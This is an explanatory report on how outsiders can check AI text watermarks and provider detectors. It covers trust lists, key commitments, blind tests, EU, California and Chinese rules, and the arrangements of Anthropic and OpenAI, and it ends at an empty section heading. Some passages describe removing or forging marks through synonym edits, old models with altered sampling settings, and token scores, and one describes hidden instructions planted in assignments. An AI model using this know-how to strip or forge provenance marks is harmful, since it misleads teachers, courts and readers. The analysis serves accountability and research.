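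C2PA decides what goes on its list through a conformance program. A certification authority that meets C2PA's certificate policy may issue certificates to products that have passed a security evaluation. According to C2PA, an Administering Authority vets the products, and a product may have to provide evidence from its hardware before it gets a certificate. The certificate also records an assurance level, which reflects how well the product protects its keys and software.

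In the first phase of this vetting, companies only had to declare that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). Companies that depend on the list also help run C2PA. OpenAI, for example, is on the steering committee and is a conforming generator of signed files, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

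C2PA also has two trust lists, an official one and an older, interim one that it froze on January 1, 2026. Certificates already on the interim list stay valid until they expire. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* states that C2PA's Verify tool still uses the interim list and will move to the official one at some point. Until then, files from a newly certified product could pass in a tool that uses the official list but show an unknown signer in Verify.

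Even a correct list cannot guarantee that each signer's key is safe. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* cites a key management failure in Nikon's Z6 III camera in September 2025. Someone who can misuse a camera's key can put a valid signature on a misleading picture, and the certificate chain will still pass verification until the authority revokes the certificate.

An image file can store a signed note alongside the picture. Plain text is only a sequence of characters, with no separate place for a signature. A program could write the signature in invisible characters, but anyone can delete these, and many programs strip them automatically. They also make readers suspicious. In 2025, people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI said they were a by-product of training.

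A public-key watermark instead embeds the signature in the text itself, and the provider could publish the matching certificate. But like the other methods, this only changes whom the verifier has to trust.

| Method | No longer has to be believed | Still has to be believed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed file metadata | Whoever passed the file on | The list, the certification authority and the signer |
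| Public-key watermark | The provider's answer about the text | Whoever links the key to the provider, and the provider's promise to sign only its model's text |
| Private detector with a zero-knowledge proof | The provider's calculation | The provider's promise that it marks its text with this key |
| Shared key held by a laboratory | The provider's answer about the text | The laboratory, and the provider's word that this is the right key |

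### A provider that denies a defamatory passage

Suppose a website publishes a 200-token passage that falsely accuses a pharmacist of selling stolen drugs. The pharmacist believes a company's chatbot wrote it and sues the company. The company runs its own detector and tells the court it found no watermark.

This answer could be honest even if the chatbot wrote the passage. OpenAI's detector misses about 20% of unedited psychology passages of this length. The passage may also never have had a watermark. Rijo reports that when OpenAI announced its text watermark in October 2026, API customers could opt in, but OpenAI was still some weeks away from marking ChatGPT's text in the EU. The pharmacist would therefore need to know which product wrote the passage, when and where.

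Suppose the court thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot wrote the passage before it sees the test result, and knows that the watermark was switched on and nobody edited the text. The detector finds 80% of marked passages and wrongly flags 1% of others. The next table shows how much a report of "no watermark found" should change the court's estimate, depending on how likely the company is to hide a positive result.

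| Chance that the company hides a positive result | Chance that its chatbot wrote the passage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 100% | 50% |

If a company would deny finding the watermark whether or not it was there, its denial is no evidence. An admission that it found the watermark is more convincing than usual because it harms the company's case. When a provider accuses a rival of training on its model's text, it gains from finding its own watermark, so a reported detection is less convincing than usual and a reported failure to detect is more so.

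The pharmacist can check almost none of this herself. She can get new text from the chatbot and ask the company to test it, which would show that the detector works now, but she would learn nothing about the disputed passage.

She would most like to see a complete record of the chatbot's answers. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) uses such a record to define when a text is attributable to the provider. The record is a ledger of every prompt and response, and the provider can add entries but not delete them. A text is attributable if a fixed rule, such as an exact match with part of a logged response, connects it to the ledger. A watermark is "faithful" if nobody can feasibly find a text on which the detector and the ledger disagree.

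Song and Shahabi call the ledger unrealistic but use it as a standard for judging watermarks. A court can order a search of whatever conversations the company has kept, but the company controls those records too and may have deleted them for good privacy reasons.

A reader of Aaronson's blog suggested a simpler record, in which Anthropic would split every answer into chunks, store a hash of each chunk and let anyone check whether a given hash is in the database. Another reader asked what would stop the company from adding text that its model never wrote.

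Independent daily timestamps would help with both problems. The company could not backdate an entry for a text it first saw in a lawsuit, and it would have to decide what to leave out before knowing which answers would cause trouble. It could still leave out every answer that accuses a named person, though customers could discover this by looking up their own answers. But changing a single word changes the hash of the chunk that contains it, so that chunk would no longer match its entry. A public database would also raise the privacy problem that Aaronson saw in stored copies.

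### Commitments and logs of keys

A provider can easily deny that its model wrote a text by running the test with the wrong key, since even a fully marked passage will then almost always look unmarked. A court therefore needs to know that the provider is testing with the key it used when the passage was written.

*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) sets out a procedure for settling disputes over who owns a graph neural network, a model for data such as molecules or social networks. The same steps would work for text. Before releasing a model, the owner publishes a commitment to the key, the detector, the threshold and the calibration method. An independent service timestamps the commitment, which includes a long random number so that nobody can guess the settings. In a dispute, the owner reveals everything to an auditor, who checks it against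 the commitment and runs the test as specified.

The auditor may not adjust the settings, search for other keys or leave out failed tests. If no valid commitment exists, the result is inconclusive. A court that applied this rule to the pharmacist's case would disregard the company's denial unless the company had committed to its key in time.

A commitment still doesn't show that the company used the key, because the company could commit to one key and mark its text with another. To rule this out, the auditor needs a positive control, a set of texts known to come from the same product in the same period. An independent body could buy 100 answers a month from each major chatbot and store them with timestamps. If the committed key finds the watermark in about 80 of the 100 answers from the month in question, the company was marking its text with that key. If it finds the watermark in one or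 none, something is wrong with the key or the marking.

The signed specification that Luan and colleagues require for VOW also names the products whose text the provider promises to mark. Someone still has to sample that text to check whether the provider keeps the promise.

A provider that changes its keys needs a commitment for each one. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, explains that a provider may have to replace a stolen key and that most schemes make replacement easy. A public log could list each key's commitment, the models and products that use it, the detector version and the dates. Each entry would contain a hash of the one before it, so anyone with an old copy of the log could see if the provider had changed or removed an entry.

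If the log shows several keys from the months before the passage appeared, the auditor would test the passage with each key and apply a stricter threshold, as with multiple model versions. The log and the keys would also have to remain available after the company retires the detector.

### Blind tests and a second detector

In a blind test, outsiders submit texts whose origin they know but the provider does not. Suppose they submit 3,000 human-written texts and the detector flags none of them. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

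That limit applies only to the kind of text in the sample. Testing on English news articles would reveal little about how the detector handles essays by people still learning English. The testers would need 30,000 texts to establish the same limit separately for ten languages. Nemecek and colleagues found that no provider had published how its detector was calibrated or reported results by language and user group.

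The test also doesn't help the pharmacist, because the company can answer honestly about all 3,000 texts and lie about hers. Adding marked texts to the test doesn't solve this. Suppose the testers submit 1,000 marked passages to a detector that should find 80% of them, and the company hides one positive result in every 100. The detection rate falls to 79.2%, but chance alone would often move it by two percentage points either way. If the company lied only about texts in lawsuits, the test results wouldn't change.

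A second detector, run by an independent body with the same key, is much better at exposing such lies. Key-only detection always gives the same score for the same text, key and rules, so the two detectors should never disagree. If the company hid one positive result in every 100, comparing the detectors on 1,000 marked passages would produce about eight disagreements, each of which would require an explanation. The independent body can also test the disputed passage, so the court no longer needs the company's answer.

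The court then has to trust the independent body, which could leak the key, forge text or depend on the company for its funding. That body is still a better root of trust than the defendant because it has no stake in this lawsuit and the court can replace it if it performs badly.

If no such body exists, the pharmacist can try to submit the passage before the company knows she plans to sue. She could ask an organisation with access to the detector to include the passage in a batch of 100 unrelated texts. If the company signs its answers, a "watermark found" result from before the lawsuit would make a later denial hard to defend.

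VOW would protect her even after she sues, because it hides the text from the company and exposes a false answer. If the company refused to take part, the court could order it to cooperate or could take the refusal into account. She would still have to show that the watermark was switched on for the product that wrote the passage.

### Who gains from an independent check

Providers have little commercial reason to make their watermarks easy to check. Liu and colleagues argue that marking text mainly benefits the public, while the provider risks losing customers who don't want their writing labelled as machine-made. Those customers can switch to a rival or run an open model themselves. Aaronson reports that losing customers this way was OpenAI's main worry when it decided against his watermark. After Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest.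 A tool claiming to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

The uses of a watermark that benefit providers don't require outsiders to have a detector. A provider can use its watermark to keep its own model's text out of its training data, or to find out whether a competitor has trained on that text. A dishonest provider could also use it to cheat on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, by recognising its own model's answers and voting for them.

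Liability gives companies another reason to avoid strong detection. A company that fears lawsuits like the pharmacist's can choose a weak watermark or a very strict threshold. Its detector would then miss most of its model's texts without the company having to lie about the results. A commitment to the key would not reveal this, but published detection rates would, if someone independent measured them.

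A provider that marks its text can lose customers to rivals, so each company would rather the others went first. A legal requirement can solve this by applying to all of them. Supporters of a requirement compare watermarks to seat belts and food allergy labels, because the harm from unmarked text is spread over so many people that no one has enough reason to pay for prevention. Liu and colleagues accept that regulation has a role but expect it to be slow, to differ between countries and to miss models that people run themselves. They would rather start with uses where the person who wants the watermark also controls it.

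Providers still have good arguments for keeping control of detection. Attackers can use an open detector to forge watermarks. More detectors would also mean more organisations handling private texts. If watermarks carried account numbers, there would be more ways to find out who wrote something. People may also misread weak results. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies "with significant limitations", and the company is giving researchers access first.

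These reasons justify limiting who can run a detector and how much detail it returns, but not making the provider the only judge of its own conduct. A few accredited laboratories could protect the key and explain weak results at least as carefully as a company defending itself in court. The privacy argument also applies to providers, since anyone who uses a provider's online detector usually has to send it the text. Providers could publish their detectors' error rates to prevent people from misreading the results.

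### Watermarks that the verifier plants

Sometimes the person who wants to check a text also writes part of the prompt. For example, a teacher sets the essay question, and someone who suspects that a bot runs a dating profile can choose what to ask it. In *Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet*, Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues (2026) use this influence over the prompt to let the checker and the model's provider agree on a secret key without the bot's operator noticing. They call the result an interactive watermark.

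Their main version builds on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two parties to create a shared secret over a public channel. In outline, it works like this:

1. The examiner picks a secret number, computes a public value from it and hides this value in the wording of an ordinary-looking question.
2. If the bot's operator passes the question to the provider's model, the provider finds the hidden value and combines it with a secret number of its own.
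3. The examiner combines their own secret number with the provider's public value and gets the same key. Someone who sees only the public values cannot feasibly compute it.
4. The provider marks the answer with this key, and the examiner tests for the mark.

Brimhall and colleagues also describe a version in which the two sides share a key in advance. They argue that earlier proposals did not specify who may mark a text and who may check it. Their method lets the person asking the question check the text.

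The examiner runs the test, so they no longer have to believe the provider's answer about a text. They still rely on the provider to look for hidden values in questions and mark the answers, but they can check this by asking the provider's chatbot a similar question directly and testing the reply. A missing mark in the other party's reply proves little, since that party could be a person, a bot that uses a different model, or a bot whose software rewords each question first.

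A positive result may also convince only the examiner. The examiner has the same key as the provider, so the examiner could have written a watermarked answer and claimed it came from the bot.

A teacher can plant a watermark without the provider's help. *Detecting Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste in Homework* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes hiding an invisible instruction in the assignment. A student who pastes the whole assignment into a chatbot also pastes the instruction. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the instruction is to prefer words that begin with certain letters. If half of the words in ordinary essays begin with those letters, a 400-word essay should contain about 200 of them, with a standard deviation of about 10. An essay with 240 would be four standard deviations above the average.

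The teacher is now the root of trust. There are about 10 million ways to choose 13 of the 26 letters, so a teacher who picked the letters after reading an essay could find a set that made almost any student look guilty. The teacher could rule this out by depositing the instruction with the examinations office before handing out the assignment. Liu and colleagues see a similar danger in peer review, where authors could plant an instruction in their paper and then accuse critical reviewers of using AI. They want the conference organisers to plant it instead.

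The method has practical weaknesses too. A student who uses a screen reader may hear the hidden instruction and follow it in good faith. Providers also train their models to ignore hidden instructions in documents, because attackers use such instructions to take control of AI systems. Liu and colleagues suggest that providers could agree to recognise certain patterns, much as photocopiers detect a pattern of small circles on banknotes and block copying. Someone would then have to decide who may use those patterns.

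None of this would help the pharmacist, who had no part in writing the prompt.

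## What the law requires of watermark detectors

A provider that offers a chatbot in the European Union must also offer a way to detect its output. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and to make that content detectable as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat marking and detection as two parts of one duty, so a provider that marks its text but gives nobody the means to detect the mark does not comply.

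The duty to mark text took effect on August 2, 2026 for systems that reach the EU market from that date. Older systems had until December 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). A verifier who tests an essay from October 2026 therefore has to know when the provider released the system, because an older chatbot could lawfully produce unmarked text that month.

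Under the European Commission's guidelines, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, source code, very short strings and messages that only machines read do not need a mark. Standard editing, such as AI translation, is also exempt, but summaries and substantial rewrites need a mark. The researcher who has Claude translate a Portuguese paper could lawfully receive unmarked English, although Anthropic marks such text anyway.

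A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems built by the company that developed their underlying general-purpose model, which should include Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. Anyone can file a complaint. The pharmacist could complain that a company offers no working detector, but the authority would examine the company's compliance, not her defamation claim.

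### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

The Act requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it does not define a good detector. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* fills in the details. Six independent experts appointed by the AI Office, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on June 10, 2026.

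Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. The Commission found it adequate on July 8 and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did the same on July 9, according to the law firm Morais Leitão. As a result, authorities will mainly check whether a signatory does what the Code requires. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. It may have to compare its own measures with those in the Code and answer more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. Signatories must accept every commitment in the section for providers, the section for deployers (organisations that use AI systems professionally), or both.

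By November 18, the European Commission had listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The voluntary Code therefore covers most well-known chatbots. Signing it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

The Commission's guidelines of July 20 interpret the Act itself, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved only their content that day and postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By November 5, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

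### Three forms of detector

Signatories must provide a detector for every kind of mark they use, in one or more of three forms: a public specification from which anyone can build the detector, software, or a cloud service that other programs can query.

The first two forms are risky for a watermark with a single shared key. A specification that lets strangers run the test must include the key, and an attacker can extract a key from software on their own computer. A provider that uses Gumbel-max or SynthID-Text will therefore probably choose a cloud service. An open specification would suit a public-key watermark better.

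The European Commission's guidelines let providers rely on their own detectors only until a standard one emerges that works for every provider's marks, is secure, protects privacy and runs on the user's own device. None of the text watermarks described earlier could support such a detector yet, because those that outsiders can test are either too easy to forge or too easy to break by editing. Unless researchers solve this problem, providers could keep relying on their own detectors for years.

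Detection must be free, except that a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users and substantial running costs may charge for unusually heavy use. No signatory may charge regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions or civil society organisations, or limit how many texts they submit.

Unlimited queries are hard to reconcile with the Code's advice to use rate limits against attackers. Signatories may also report which parts of a text their model wrote or changed. This could be risky, because token scores made forgery practical in tests by Milis and colleagues. A detector that locates the marked words more precisely would be more useful to an expert user who wanted to forge a text, or to anyone who stole that user's login.

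### Short text and expert-only access

Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Free-form text means plain characters without a surrounding file. It cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Images and files such as PDFs need both signed metadata and a watermark.

Text shorter than 200 tokens is exempt because watermarks in it are often too weak to detect. Bontcheva and colleagues expect this limit to fall as methods improve. For now, the law doesn't require a mark on a 100-word phishing message or fake product review written by a model.

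Detection is also unreliable just above the limit, as OpenAI's test results show. Signatories may therefore close their text detectors to the general public if the results could mislead people. They must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, and the Code lists the same groups here as those that always get free access. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI apply this rule in different ways.

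The list includes universities and newspapers, but it omits students accused by a university, people defamed by an anonymous article, courts, defence lawyers and court-appointed experts. The list only gives examples, so a provider could still admit them.

The restriction must be temporary, but the Code sets no end date. The restriction lasts until more reliable detectors become the state of the art, and nobody has defined how reliable they must be. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Those reviews would be a natural time to set a reliability standard.

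The restriction also fits poorly with the purpose of the Act, since the guidelines require providers to make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content. Providers can reply that the Act requires only what is technically feasible, and that a public detector with a false positive rate of 1% would produce many false accusations. This is a good reason not to give everyone unexplained verdicts, but a weaker reason to refuse a student who wants to check a result that a university is using against them. A provider could let accused people request a retest through an independent laboratory, which would explain the error rate along with the result.

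### Signed results and deleted texts

Users can ask to download a detection result in a digitally signed file. The file must contain at least a hash of the submitted text, a web address or other identifier for the detector, and the time of the test.

The pharmacist could use such a file against a later denial if a journalist had tested the passage before she sued. The signature also protects an accused student from a doctored screenshot. It proves what the provider answered, but not that the answer was correct or honest.

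The required contents of the signed file do not include the detector's version, its threshold or the key it used. If the same text passed the test in March and failed in June, an outsider could not tell from the two signed files whether the company had changed its threshold, switched keys or lied. Adding a version number and a reference to a published key commitment would make such changes visible.

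The hash matches only the exact text the user submitted, so a single added space makes the file useless for the altered copy. Users must keep the original themselves because signatories have to delete submitted text immediately after the test. Signatories may keep a small amount of data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. They may not use the text to train a model unless the user has agreed to such use.

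Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage signatories to ask only for a derivative of the content that does not reveal its meaning. VOW's disguised tokens would fit this description.

Deleting submitted texts protects a patient's medical summary or a journalist's unpublished draft, but it also makes the provider harder to audit. An inspector who suspects that the provider gave false answers last year cannot rerun the test on texts it has deleted. The signed files that users have kept may be the only remaining record of the detector's answers.

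### Retired detectors and old keys

A signatory may retire a detector only if the replacement works at least as well and can still detect older marked content. A provider that changes its keys must therefore keep the old ones, and each additional key makes the test harder to pass.

Suppose a provider changes its Gumbel-max key every month. After four years, someone submits a 200-token text of unknown date. The detector has to try 48 keys, so it must raise its threshold from about 247 to about 263 to keep the overall false positive rate at 1 in 1,000. In the earlier example, where half of the tokens are forced and half have probability 0.5, the detector would then find about 19% of marked texts instead of 58%. A verifier who knows the month could avoid this loss if the detector accepted a date, but the Code does not require this.

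A company that stops offering its own detector without a replacement, for example because it goes out of business, must make the detector available to the market surveillance authorities under confidentiality rules. Old texts can then still be tested after the company is gone. If the watermark uses a shared key, handing over the detector probably also lets the authorities forge the mark, so they would need to protect the key as carefully as the company did.

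The handover is meant for the authorities' own work. The Code does not oblige them to test a text for a university, a court or a private person, and all of these could lose access when a provider closes.

### Finding the right detector

Someone with an anonymous text usually doesn't know which company's detector to try. By February 2, 2027, each signatory must solve this problem in at least one of four ways. The table shows what a verifier would learn from each and who would control the answer. Its contents are partly inferred because the systems do not exist yet.

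| Route | What a verifier learns | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Common query interface | Each provider's answer, through a single tool | Every provider, for its own mark |
| Public signpost in the content | Which detector to use | The provider whose detector the signpost names |
| Shared detector | Whether the text carries any member's mark, and perhaps whose | The consortium that runs the detector |
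| Comparable solution | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

A common interface makes it convenient to check a text with many detectors at once, but doing so could send a private letter to 20 companies when at most one company's model generated it. False positives also add up. If each of 20 detectors has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, about 18% of human-written texts will be flagged by at least one. To keep the total at 1%, each detector would have to lower its rate to about 0.05%, and would then miss more watermarked texts.

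A signpost is a second, openly readable mark that directs verifiers to the right detector. Seven bits are enough to tell 103 signatories apart, so a signpost needs much less room than an account number. But it still uses some of the model's limited freedom to choose words, and the Code does not allow it to weaken the main watermark. Attackers can also read the signpost, so they can check whether an edit has removed it. They could also add a false signpost that sends verifiers to the wrong company, whose detector would correctly report that it found nothing.

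A reliable signpost would also undermine expert-only access. If a public mark directs readers to OpenAI's detector, they can all infer that an OpenAI model probably wrote the text. Providers that restrict their text detectors because weak results can mislead people would have the same reason to worry about a public signpost, so they may prefer one of the other routes for text and use signposts mainly for images and video.

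A consortium's shared detector could forward each text to the members or test it with their keys. If it held the keys, it could serve as the second detector that the pharmacist needed, but a single leak would let attackers forge every member's watermark. The consortium must admit any signatory that wants to join, including small companies, but its members can all be providers. Rival providers might expose each other's false answers, but they also share an interest in avoiding lawsuits over harmful text.

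### Who tests the detectors

Signatories test their own detectors and must measure error rates on content of different lengths and subjects, after ordinary edits such as paraphrasing, and under deliberate attack. Until the AI Office endorses common benchmarks, signatories may use their own. Involving outside experts in the tests is optional.

Authorities can make a reasoned request for a company's documentation and access to its marking and detection systems. An authority could then run the blind tests described earlier, or compare its own results with the company's answers. The Code does not require regular inspections, so whether an authority does this will depend on its staff and priorities.

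The Code calls for low error rates and "a high level of reliability", but it sets no maximum error rate and has no explicit requirement to publish test results. A university may therefore receive a positive result without knowing whether the detector wrongly flags 1 unmarked essay in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

The Code's lack of a numerical limit on error rates is understandable, because no recognised benchmark for text watermarks existed when the experts wrote it. A strict limit could have ruled out text watermarks altogether, and a lenient one could have given companies an excuse to stop improving them. But these reasons do not justify keeping measured error rates private. A company that has already run the tests could publish the results with little extra work, giving separate figures for each language and text length.

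IP Stars makes the more basic objection that the mark does not have to be visible, so it helps only people who think to use a detector. The guidelines allow this. People must receive the information by the moment of first exposure, which the guidelines define as the moment when someone chooses to check.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes. It also requires labels on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Code encourages signatories to get their detectors built into platforms, where checks could run automatically. Neither measure covers a student's essay or a threat in a private email, so the recipient would still have to find someone with access to a detector.

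### AI origin or a named account

Article 50(2) does not require a provider to trace text to an account. According to the guidelines, the duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. The Code encourages them to include the company's name, the AI system's name and the time of creation in a file's metadata, but no user's name. A provider that wanted to hide account numbers in its text would need a separate justification under data protection law.

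California's AI Transparency Act also aims to identify the system. The state legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU rules. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors. These companies must offer a free public detector for images, video and audio, but the law does not cover text.

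For the media it covers, the California law requires more detail than Article 50(2). As far as technically feasible, the hidden disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier for the item, not the user. The detector must report the information about the system but may not reveal personal information. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day in violation counts separately. The law does not set up an independent audit of detectors.

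China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, require a visible notice at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle of AI-generated text. Files also need a hidden label in their metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the item. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format and adds fields for the platform that distributes the file. The rules encourage digital watermarks but do not require them.

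Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader declares that AI was involved, or the platform detects other signs of AI, the platform must add a more cautious notice. The rules do not give the public a right to a detector. Providers must submit material about their labelling when they register their algorithms or undergo security assessments, which lets the government, but not outsiders, review the system.

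| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Watermark above 200 tokens, under the Code | Not covered | Visible notice, with watermarks optional |
| What the hidden mark must identify | AI origin | Provider, system, time and item | AI origin, provider and item |
| Account in the mark | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Public access to a detector | Required, but providers may limit text detectors to experts | Required for images, video and audio | Not required |
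| Testing of the detector | By the provider, with access for authorities | No independent audit required | Government review of labelling material |

The Chinese rules come closest to making a person identifiable. A provider may leave out the visible notice at a user's request, but it must then make the user responsible for labelling the content and keep records for at least six months of who received it. Separate rules from 2023 require providers to verify users' identities. An investigator with a labelled file could take the item number in its metadata to the provider and ask for the matching record. If someone copies only the text into an email, the metadata is not copied, so the investigator has no number to look up.

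## Who may use the text detectors of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI offer free public tools for checking images, but none accepts plain text. Anthropic and OpenAI let selected organisations test text, as the Code allows. The table compares the three arrangements as of December 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain | SynthID-Text |
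| Where text is marked | Worldwide, on supported models | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and API customers anywhere who switch it on | Gemini |
| User identifier in the mark | None, according to Anthropic | None in the published method | None in the published method |
| Who may test text | Eligible organisations and some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Nobody through the public portal, though the Code entitles verified experts to access |
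| Answer for text | Whether it finds a Claude mark | Whether it finds an OpenAI mark | None through the portal |
| Published for outside testing | The name of the method, but no settings or error rates | A technical report and some detection rates, with code to follow | A paper and code, but not Gemini's key |

### Anthropic's private preview

Anthropic calls its text detector a private preview. It is open to the groups the Code lists, such as regulators, media and educational organisations, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Organisations can request access through an online form, and Anthropic plans to admit more over time.

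Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because, it said in August, it has no durable way yet to limit the mark to one region. But the only civil society groups eligible for its detector preview are those in the EU. A consumer group in Brazil could therefore receive marked text every day without qualifying to test it.

By December, 19 Claude models supported the watermark in Anthropic's own products, and all except Opus 3 also supported it through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Six older models (Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) may not mark text reliably when a developer changes the temperature or the cut-offs for unlikely tokens (top_k and top_p). Someone who wants unmarked text can therefore pick one of these models and change a setting, and the finished text will not show that they did.

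Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* points out that Anthropic has not disclosed its settings for SynthID-Text, which affect how a score should be interpreted. In unmarked text, the 0s and 1s average one half, with a standard deviation that depends on the number of tokens and tournament rounds. For 200 tokens and 30 rounds, the standard deviation is about 0.0065, so an average of 0.52 or higher would occur by chance in about one text in 1,000. With 10 rounds, it would occur in about one in 27.

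### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its text watermark on October 5, 2026. It said it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU over the following weeks. The transition period for older systems ended on December 2, so EU users should now be getting marked text. API customers in any country can switch the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default.

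ChatGPT watermarks an essay by default for a student in Berlin but not for one in London. A British university therefore learns almost nothing from a negative result on OpenAI's detector about whether ChatGPT wrote an essay, even an unedited one. According to Rijo, OpenAI chose the regional approach to have "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

textGrain addresses a weakness of plain Gumbel-max, which gives the same answer whenever a user repeats a prompt. Fan Xiaoli (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, interviewed Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, who explained the idea with the sentence "The weather today is very ...". Suppose the model gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% chance each. Half of all possible keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the chance is still 50%, but under any one key the next word remains partly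 random.

An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, and a choice at 70% to 30% has about 0.88 bits. The watermark in Li's example therefore removes about 12% of this entropy, while Gumbel-max removes all of it. textGrain lets the provider set this share in advance as an entropy budget.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the full procedure. For each token, it works roughly like this:

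1. The key sorts the vocabulary into a few blocks and gives each block a random score in each of several columns.
2. In every column, the sampler shifts probability towards the blocks with high scores. The columns must still average out to the model's own probabilities, and the shift must stay within the entropy budget.
3. The sampler picks a column in a way that the detector can reproduce, draws a block using that column's probabilities, and then draws a token from the block in the usual proportions.
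4. The detector looks up the score of the chosen token's block, converts it to a number Y between 0 and 1, and adds −ln(1 − Y) to the total, as in Gumbel-max detection.

The detector needs the key but not the model or the prompt, so OpenAI could let an independent laboratory run it without sharing the model.

Leaving the model more freedom makes the mark harder to find. In the earlier 200-token text, half the tokens are forced and half are even choices. If the key favours one word in each even choice by 70% to 30%, a detector that counts favoured words would find about 70% of such texts at a 1% false positive rate. Gumbel-max would find about 85%.

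Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove a similar result for long texts. If nobody has edited a text of n tokens, a Gumbel-max mark remains detectable in theory as long as the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks more slowly than 1/n. With a fixed number of columns, textGrain requires that uncertainty to shrink more slowly than 1/√n. They attribute the loss to textGrain's columns because they can construct another watermark that preserves as much randomness and is easier to detect. They also propose a test that uses the same token scores as OpenAI's test and, in theory, misses fewer marked texts as length grows. Both are at the University of Pennsylvania, where Li is a postdoctoral researcher, but could do this analysis only because OpenAI had published its method.

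### How often OpenAI's detector finds the mark

OpenAI tested its detector with a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo and Fan Xiaoli report the same results for psychology passages, and Fan Xiaoli also gives the length of the edited passages.

| Passage | Marked passages found |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% |
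| Editing test, 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, 25% replaced | 17% |

The figure therefore fell to 17% from 92%, not from the 80% often given alongside it. It would probably be even lower for a 200-token passage with a quarter of its words replaced.

Small edits reduce detection so much because each one changes several scores. If each token's score depends on that token and the two before it, replacing 10% of the tokens at random would leave about 73% of the scores intact, and replacing 25% would leave about 42%. Starting from 92%, a rough calculation gives detection rates of about 66% and 23%, close to what OpenAI measured.

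Detection also depends on the text's subject and language. According to Rijo, OpenAI described detection as "substantially lower" for content such as mathematics, which leaves less choice of words. Li told Fan Xiaoli that settings tuned on English text would need adjusting for Chinese. The same may be true of Finnish or Hungarian, which OpenAI also has to watermark.

OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. On December 2, Mistral reported that its own watermark beat both. In Mistral's tests on 256-token answers, its watermark had a detection rate of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Each company found its own method at least as good as its rivals', so a comparison by independent researchers would be more convincing. Mistral's results also apply to the published textGrain method and don't establish how well OpenAI's detector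 works on ChatGPT's text.

### Google's public detector

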